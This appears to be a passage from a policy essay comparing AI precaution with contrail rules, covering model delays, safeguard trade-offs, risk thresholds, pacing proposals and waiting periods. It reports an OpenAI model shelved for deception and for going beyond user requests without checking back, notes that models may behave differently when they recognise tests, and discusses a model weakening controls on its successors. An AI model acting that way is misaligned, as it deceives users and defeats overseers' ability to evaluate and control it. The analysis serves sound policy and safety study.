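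Users have also been affected more at times than the 0.05% suggests. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and had a less capable model answer them instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, and that another firm, Vals AI, had nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions refused.

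Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knew its crude biology classifier would frustrate legitimate users, and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier, which would clearly have been worse for users outside biology.

In August 2026, an improved classifier cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. So Anthropic is now content for Fable 5 to answer most of the questions that were diverted at launch, such as how to interpret a blood test. Professional biologists and drug developers still can't use the model for much of their work, because a treatment and a weapon can require the same experiments. The research that happens later or not at all as a result may be the largest loss, and refusal rates don't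 measure it.

Anthropic put heavy safeguards on Fable 5 against some uses even though it judged that the model had not yet crossed the higher threshold for them. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that developers now make many decisions in this grey area between thresholds, and proposes adding warning levels there. This would make it easier to predict when a developer will act, and harder for the developer to choose a stopping point after seeing the results.

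### Delaying a model

OpenAI has also delayed a model before knowing how much harm it could do. In August 2026, a model called Astra did so well in early tests that the company could not rule out "critical" ability in cyberattacks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports. A model at that level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra while it improved security. The new controls included isolated test environments and monitoring of all the model's work as an agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

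OpenAI had separately stopped some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says OpenAI held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August under stricter safety and security requirements. These pauses protected against harm during development, which safeguards on the released product can't prevent.

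OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the newer model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

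In this case OpenAI had seen the bad behaviour but didn't know how much damage it would do among millions of users. Jain's phrase, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", implies a form of satisficing in which a model that falls short of a minimum standard stays unreleased, however useful it might be. Staff can't argue away a fixed standard as a launch date approaches, but such a standard treats a near miss like a bad failure.

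OpenAI might have made the same decision by calculation. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model's main expected improvement was in handling tasks without human assistance. People get that benefit only if they leave the model alone to work, which is also when deception and overreach do the most damage. OpenAI would therefore have had a commercial reason to hold the model back, even without concern for the public.

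The cancellation was less costly than it sounds, because the training money was already spent and customers still had GPT-6 Astra. They went without the improvement only until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If that improvement was worth $200 million a month (an invented figure), six weeks without it cost $300 million, and the delay was worthwhile if release would have done more than $300 million of harm in that time. Nobody will find out whether it would have, because an unreleased model causes no incidents to count.

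### Keeping a discovery secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments and private messages. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They believe the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted both companies to pause this research, but they announced no pause in their statement.

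If the companies keep a weakness secret, they can still publish it later, but they can't take a publication back. Their position is similar to that of the owner who keeps a forest standing until more is known about it. Unlike an unused forest, though, a system with a hidden weakness could do damage while it remains in use.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research, because she thinks no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The strength of her objection depends on how quickly others would make the same discoveries. Suppose that replacing a broken system takes three years, and that a hostile group has a 20% chance each year of discovering the weakness independently. If the engineers who must replace the system learn of the weakness now, the chance that attackers find it before the replacement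 is finished is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If the engineers learn of it in two years, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

Telling the engineers also creates a risk of leaks. In this example, telling them now is still better unless the chance of an immediate leak is above 36%. If the chance of rediscovery were only 2% a year, that limit would fall to about 4%, and staying silent for two years might be wise. At least two companies have already made findings that worried them, which is some evidence that rediscovery isn't rare.

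On these grounds, a pause in the research would be harder to justify than secrecy. It would not fix weaknesses that others can find, and it would give the people who design replacements less warning of what those replacements need to withstand.

### Measures for a harm that may not exist

Nobody knows whether an AI model can suffer, but in August 2025 Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer apps if a user was persistently abusive and attempts to redirect the discussion had failed. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had tended to avoid harmful tasks and had shown what looked like distress. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status, and described the measure as one of several low-cost steps it was taking in case Claude did. In November 2025 it also promised to keep the weights (the numbers that define a model) of its publicly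 released models for at least as long as the company exists.

These measures impose little burden. If the model ends a conversation, the user can start another immediately, and Anthropic told the model not to end conversations when someone might be at risk of harming themselves or others. Storing a model's weights takes only disk space, which is far cheaper than keeping the model running for customers.

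But a low cost is not enough to justify a measure, because there are too many inexpensive things one could do for a being that might have feelings. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a way to choose among them in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). Birch first asks whether there is an evidence-based, realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be good enough to show what might harm the being and which precautions might help. Any precaution must then be proportionate to the risk, which for Birch means permissible in principle, adequate to reduce the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats comparable risks. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to make these judgements because they involve values as well as science.

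Ending abusive conversations does well on permissibility and burden, but its adequacy is harder to judge. The measure prevents nothing if the model has no experiences. Even if it has them, abuse may be a small part of what matters to it, and nobody knows whether ending a conversation is better for the model than continuing it. Birch also warns that language models learn from so much human writing about feelings that they can produce the signs of distress whether or not they feel any. Anthropic's observation that Claude seemed distressed is therefore weaker evidence of distress than the same behaviour would be in an animal.

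Preserving weights has a clearer rationale. Deletion can't be undone, and someone may know more later about what is good for a model, so Anthropic doesn't need to know that now. The expected benefit may be tiny, but so is the cost. Neither argument would support an expensive measure, such as refusing to retire any model, and Anthropic has continued to retire models.

### A cost that Anthropic declined

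In 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* stressed in May 2025 that this commitment was voluntary. US law did not require the company to keep it.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. The company said it would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks from its models.

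Kaplan's reason is about effectiveness. A pause is certain to be expensive for the company, and it may not make the world safer. Suppose four equal developers each account for a quarter of the total risk. If one stops, the others take over 80% of its work, and each unit of that work is k times as dangerous in their hands. The pause then reduces the total risk by

25% × (1 − 0.8k).

If the rivals are equally careful, k is 1 and the pause reduces the total risk by 5%. If k is 1.25, the pause doesn't change the total risk, and if k is 1.5, the pause raises it by 5%. Anthropic considers itself more careful than its rivals, so by its own assessment k is above 1.

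Every developer can use this argument, which weakens it. If all four are equally careful, one developer pausing alone removes only 5% of the risk, but all four pausing together remove all of it. Each can then truthfully say that its own pause would achieve little. A company also has an interest in believing that k is high, and no outsider has measured it.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", citing the dropped commitment as one reason. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November.

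The old promise cost Anthropic little while its safeguards kept up with its models. It was meant to bind the company later, when stopping would be expensive and the case for continuing would look strongest to people inside the company. Anthropic can still decide to pause, as OpenAI did for two weeks in 2026, but it will have to do so while it is losing money and customers to its rivals.

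## How do the rules in the AI debate compare with those for contrails?

Anthropic hasn't said how much evidence of danger it would need before delaying a model. The wider debate over AI precaution is largely about the same question, and most positions in it match a rule someone has proposed for contrails.

### Evidence first

The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*, that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Governments could, for example, encourage testing before release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. A stricter form of this view, in which governments wait to regulate until the evidence is strong, resembles the advice of Lee, Shine and colleagues on contrails. The value of information supports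 waiting if good evidence is coming and a premature rule would be hard to undo.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had already set out the main objection, that regulators who demand very strong evidence will systematically neglect some risks, particularly new ones and those that are hard to measure. They also point out that calls for better evidence helped to delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985. These cases show how an industry can misuse such calls, but not that the calls are wrong about AI. By 1965 researchers had plenty of data linking smoking to lung cancer, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

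In practice, the two groups want similar things. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals that would help regulators find and study risks, such as independent risk assessments and incident reports, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do much more. Like the EU's reporting rules for contrails, these measures could run for years without showing whether a particular safeguard works.

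They disagree about what the default should be while the evidence is missing, and that depends partly on what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which some of Bommasani's co-authors also helped write for the state's governor, accepts simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past cases. It notes that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do enormous damage. That is true, but physicists could predict the explosion from a well-tested theory, and there is no comparable theory for predicting what a more capable AI model will do.

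The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a government-commissioned review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can study it, so governments risk adopting useless measures if they act early and being unprepared if they wait. The trial with 153 novices illustrates the difficulty, because developers had newer models by the time its results came out. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the experts recommend no specific policy.

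The dilemma is another version of Pindyck's two irreversibilities, and it is much milder for measures that are easy to stop. A developer can switch off a filter on biology questions in an afternoon if it proves useless, but a licensing system with its own agency and staff would probably stay in place even after evidence showed that it wasn't useful.

### Measures that help in most futures

Narayanan, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, and Kapoor propose a form of robust satisficing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy and deal with catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from shocks. Better software security helps whether the attacker is a person or an AI model, and a laboratory network that spots new diseases early helps against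 both natural and engineered outbreaks, so people can support either measure without agreeing on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

They also warn that drastic measures meant to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. For instance, limiting powerful models to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to use the models for defence.

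Resilience is attractive partly because people with opposite predictions can support it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply, says that Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong about what AI is, but that their policy conclusions may still be right. On this view, AI is so unusual that the West can't risk slowing its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

Resilience is much less useful against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover. Suppose a resilience programme gains 2 if AI proves to be an ordinary technology and 3 if AI can escape human control. Strict limits on development lose 5 if AI is ordinary and gain 20 if it can escape control. Anyone who asks only for a gain of at least 1 in both cases will choose resilience. Minimax regret favours the limits, because their largest regret is 7, compared with 17 for resilience. So although helping in every scenario is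 a good reason to adopt a policy, it is a poor reason to rule out other measures.

Governments also have to pay for resilience, and so far they have been reluctant to. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this reluctance in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They are answering a critic who thinks the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons justify restricting what companies can release. A fair comparison would be between the resilience governments will actually fund and the restrictions they could enforce.

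### A limit on risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose risk thresholds, which are closer to Borella and colleagues' cap. A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a release might not be allowed to raise the yearly chance of a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already use such limits. Regulators of large aircraft want a failure that would destroy the aeroplane to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

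AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model has certain abilities. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled, since people care about the harm and not the ability. But they also think risk thresholds are harder to apply reliably, so they recommend that companies use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models.

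Suppose the limit is a 0.1% yearly chance that a model helps a novice carry out a mass-casualty attack, and that 50 novices try each year. If their chances are independent, each can have at most about a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. Even if nobody succeeded in a trial, researchers would need about 150,000 participants to be 95% confident that the chance was that low, about a thousand times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. However, a developer can measure whether a model helps people with the individual steps, and a capability threshold can refer to those steps.

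The step from risk to capability still depends on guesses, such as the 50 novices. A limit on risk also leaves out the benefits, as the cap on rerouting did, so a model that would speed up cancer research faces the same limit as one that writes advertisements. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should eventually set the limit, which seems right because a company that sets its own limit can also raise it.

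### Danger expected and danger observed

A threshold works only if somebody notices when a model crosses it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims to support the view that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

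Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This finding makes a good safety record less reassuring for AI than for aviation. Airlines will meet much the same humid air next winter as last winter, so a thousand successful reroutings are good evidence about the next one. A year without a disaster from weak AI models is less informative about the stronger models that follow. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much damage, it will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards improve as well. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

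A developer can act on the danger it expects instead of waiting to observe it. Anthropic's threshold for AI models that speed up AI research is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In a securities filing in November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

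Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's announcement may therefore have been late, even though it was based on a forecast.

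Faster progress makes forecasts more important because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a developer expects a dangerous ability in 12 months and needs nine months to prepare for it. The developer can wait three months for better evidence and still be ready. If progress is twice as fast, the ability arrives in six months, and the developer will be three months late even if it starts today.

This applies the expected-value rule to models that don't exist yet. The best objection is that an expectation is easy to announce but hard for outsiders to check. It is also of little use unless someone acts on it, so a threshold that leads only to a paragraph in a filing has the same weakness as a contrail forecast that no dispatcher uses.

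### Slowing down on purpose

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that earlier policy aimed to keep options open and gain information, much as Arrow and Fisher might have advised. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies went further, signing an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to slow how fast their models' abilities grew so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

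*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. It would also hold back models whose safety and security had not kept up with their abilities. The government or licensed testers could block training inside a company as well as public releases, as the commentator Parekh explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Amodei rejects a complete stop because it would be infeasible, would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

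A delay helps only if people use it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. We can tell from the count that people were busy, but not how many of the issues were serious.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. Part of the dispute is over the threshold above which the proposed rules would apply, 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that leading models use about 100 times as many, and that Sacks thinks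 compliance costs would favor rich laboratories. If compliance cost $5 million, it would add 0.5% to a $1 billion training run but 50% to a $10 million one.

That is a good objection to the cutoff but a weaker one to the plan. Sacks wrote in October that some ideas in a draft bill by Anthropic could be reasonable if the bill applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Raising the cutoff would address much of that concern. A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be worth having, just as Google's interest in selling contrail forecasts doesn't make the forecasts wrong, but the interest is a reason to check the details. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz, who worries far more about AI than Sacks does, still judged the draft bill not clearly better than nothing,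 because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei's November outline would let states go further than the federal rules.

Sacks also disagrees about the harm. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he describes the fears as "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather rely on product liability than on a system of approvals. The European Union's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, and it leaves each developer to apply the expected-value rule with its own estimate of the harm.

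Other critics think Amodei wants far too little. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days, although Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which would allow some serious safety research. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and wants the driver to stop the car. This advice is close to maximin, and it is right if the edge is near and nobody else is driving, but Amodei disputes both conditions.

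### Repeated flights and a single catastrophe

Preventing much AI misuse is like rerouting flights, because many small successes make up for the failures. A company that handles millions of requests a day will soon learn how often its filter blocks an innocent user or misses an attempted fraud, and it can choose the setting with the best average result.

Catastrophic AI risks accumulate with each release. If each of 20 releases has an independent 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 18%, and no number of successful releases would compensate for it. The expected-value rule still gives an answer for each release, but the people applying it can no longer count on gains and losses evening out over many releases.

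Limiting the risk of a whole contrail programme made more sense than limiting the risk of each flight, and the case for limiting total risk is much stronger for catastrophic AI risk. To keep the total risk over 20 releases to 5%, a developer would have to keep the risk of each release below about 0.26%.

### What a developer can take back

Many AI safeguards, including filters, limits on new users and extra monitoring, are as easy to reverse as a decision to reroute flights, so the argument for renting equipment applies to them too.

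In AI, the activity that a safeguard controls may be irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't get the copies back, and one that loses control of a model may never regain it. This weakens the advice to learn by trying. An airline could safely try rerouting to avoid contrails or keep flying as before, and learn from either. A developer can learn from a trial of a filter, but shouldn't release an unfiltered model to find out whether it enables mass murder.

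Option value therefore favours precaution more strongly for AI than for contrails, but some precautions can't be undone either. A developer that gives up six weeks of its lead for a delay that proves unnecessary won't get them back, and large companies will soon defend a law that protects them, which makes it harder to repeal.

### Checking the estimates

Contrail models rest on physics that scientists have studied for decades, and satellites can show whether a predicted contrail appeared. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent", to put it generously. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI model might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them.

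An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment. Contrail observations do not have this problem, because ice crystals form in the same way whether or not a satellite is overhead.

A limit such as "no more than a 5% risk of net harm" is affected most by this, because it is only as reliable as the estimated probability. Borella and colleagues couldn't fully check their stated risks either, but they had forecasts with known errors and a weather record to compare them with. The expected-value rule is also affected when some possible harms are thousands of times larger than others.

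The break-even harm and comparisons between safeguards work better for AI. A developer can calculate the break-even harm without knowing how likely the harm is. If two filters cost the same and one stops everything the other stops and more, the developer can choose between them without knowing how much harm an attack would do. Minimax regret and robust satisficing also remain usable, although their results then depend heavily on the choice of scenarios.

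### Ground lost to rivals

An AI developer that slows down may lose work to less careful rivals, as in the earlier example of a pause by one of four developers. By contrast, an airline that burns 1% more fuel to avoid a contrail doesn't cause its competitors to make worse ones. This difference mainly weakens the expected-value rule as applied by a single company, because how well the measure works depends on what others do.

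The argument applies much more to some precautions than to others. Parekh reports from Amodei's essay that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. A classifier that adds 1% to computing costs hardly affects the race between them.

Amodei also argues that precautions can spread between companies. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from someone with a reason to believe it, but the effect could be large. Suppose four developers each account for a quarter of the total risk, and a safeguard halves the risk from any company that adopts it. One adopter cuts total risk by 12.5%. If each of the other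 three has a one in three chance of copying it, the expected reduction doubles to 25%.

A regulator should count business lost to rivals differently from the company that loses it. Suppose a delay costs a developer $300 million in sales, and its rivals gain $250 million of them. The economy as a whole has lost only about $50 million. The extra fuel for a rerouted flight, by contrast, is a loss to the whole economy. If one rule applies to every developer, less of the work moves elsewhere and the expected-value rule works again, except where work moves to developers in countries that don't adopt the shared rule.

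### Who estimates the harm?

Google, Contrails.org and the airlines all have a stake in the contrail estimates, but their interests conflict, and anyone with satellite images can check some of the claims.

An AI developer often estimates the harm, owns the evidence and pays for the precaution, which gives it a reason to find that the harm is small. If new rules would hurt its rivals more, as Sacks suspects, it may also have a reason to find that the harm is large. Either way, a low break-even harm is less convincing when the company has chosen both numbers being compared.

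Outside reviewers help, but the developer limits what they can see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report in October, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it made no redactions. METR saw far more for its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, but readers must take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

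Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety when companies don't make structured claims that anyone could show to be false. Expected-value calculations and limits on risk both depend on such claims. A default that puts the burden of proof on the developer works better without them, since withholding evidence then counts against the developer. Rules about things outsiders can observe also work without them, such as whether a developer used a new model for a forbidden purpose during a fixed waiting period.

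### Working through a waiting period

Anthropic's 14-day wait is already selective. It applies only to models that advance the frontier, and only to research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can use the new model immediately. The wait is meant to give people time to examine a model before it is used to improve its successors.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer loses $10 million for each day it keeps a new model out of capability research. The danger is that the model has a hidden flaw and passes it on to the next model, or weakens the controls on that next model. Testers have a 40% chance of finding and fixing such a flaw within 14 days and an 80% chance within 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range.

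A few research tasks may carry most of the danger, just as a few flights cause most contrail warming, so the developer should look for those tasks first. They might be changes to training data, to the reward signals used in training, and to monitoring software. Suppose these tasks account for a tenth of the research's value but 80% of its expected harm. The developer can then compare several proposals instead of accepting or rejecting just one, much as Borella and colleagues' software did better by searching 50 routes.

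| Tasks that have to wait | Cost | Share of harm removed | Best choice if the expected harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | below $44 million |
| Riskiest tenth, 14 days | $14 million | 32% | $44 million to $191 million |
| Riskiest tenth, 75 days | $75 million | 64% | $191 million to $1.6 billion |
| All, 14 days | $140 million | 40% | never |
| Riskiest tenth for 75 days, the rest for 14 | $201 million | 72% | $1.6 billion to $6.9 billion |
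| All, 75 days | $750 million | 80% | above $6.9 billion |

The last column comes from applying the break-even rule to each step up in cost. For example, moving from 14 to 75 days for the riskiest tenth costs another $61 million and removes another 32% of the harm, so it is worthwhile if the harm exceeds $61 million/0.32, or $191 million.

A 14-day wait for everything is never the best choice here, because making only the riskiest tasks wait 75 days costs about half as much and removes more of the harm. People who put the expected harm anywhere between $191 million and $1.6 billion can agree on that option. Someone who sees a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe expects $10 billion of harm and will want everything to wait 75 days. The search can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that the extra $549 million for the longest wait buys only another 8% reduction.

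The result depends on knowing which tasks are risky. If the developer can't tell, so that any tenth of the tasks carries a tenth of the harm, a 14-day wait for all capability research is best when the expected harm is between $350 million and about $1.5 billion. Above that, a 75-day wait for everything is best. Anthropic's actual policy therefore makes more sense for a company that doesn't yet trust its ability to identify the dangerous tasks.

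The problem is also harder for AI because humid air doesn't respond to forecasts, while a model trying to influence its successors might use whichever tasks its developer had left open. The developer should keep some checks on the other nine-tenths of tasks and choose which ones to check at random.

Both the 80% and the testers' chances of finding a flaw are guesses that a trial could improve. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, but with only a few frontier models a year, there will be few waits to learn from. The developer could learn faster by training known flaws into copies of a model and giving them to testers who don't know what to look for. If the testers found 20 of 50 planted flaws within 14 days, the estimated chance of finding a flaw in that time would be 40%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 54%. The real uncertainty would be larger because copies of one model share many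 features, as flights on the same night share a forecast. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than accidental ones.

Even so, the trial would cost little and put nobody outside the company at risk. The developer should say in advance what result would change the policy. If testers were still finding many of the planted flaws in the third month, 14 days would be too short for the riskiest tasks. If they found nearly all of them in the first week, a longer wait would need another justification, such as time to fix what they had found.
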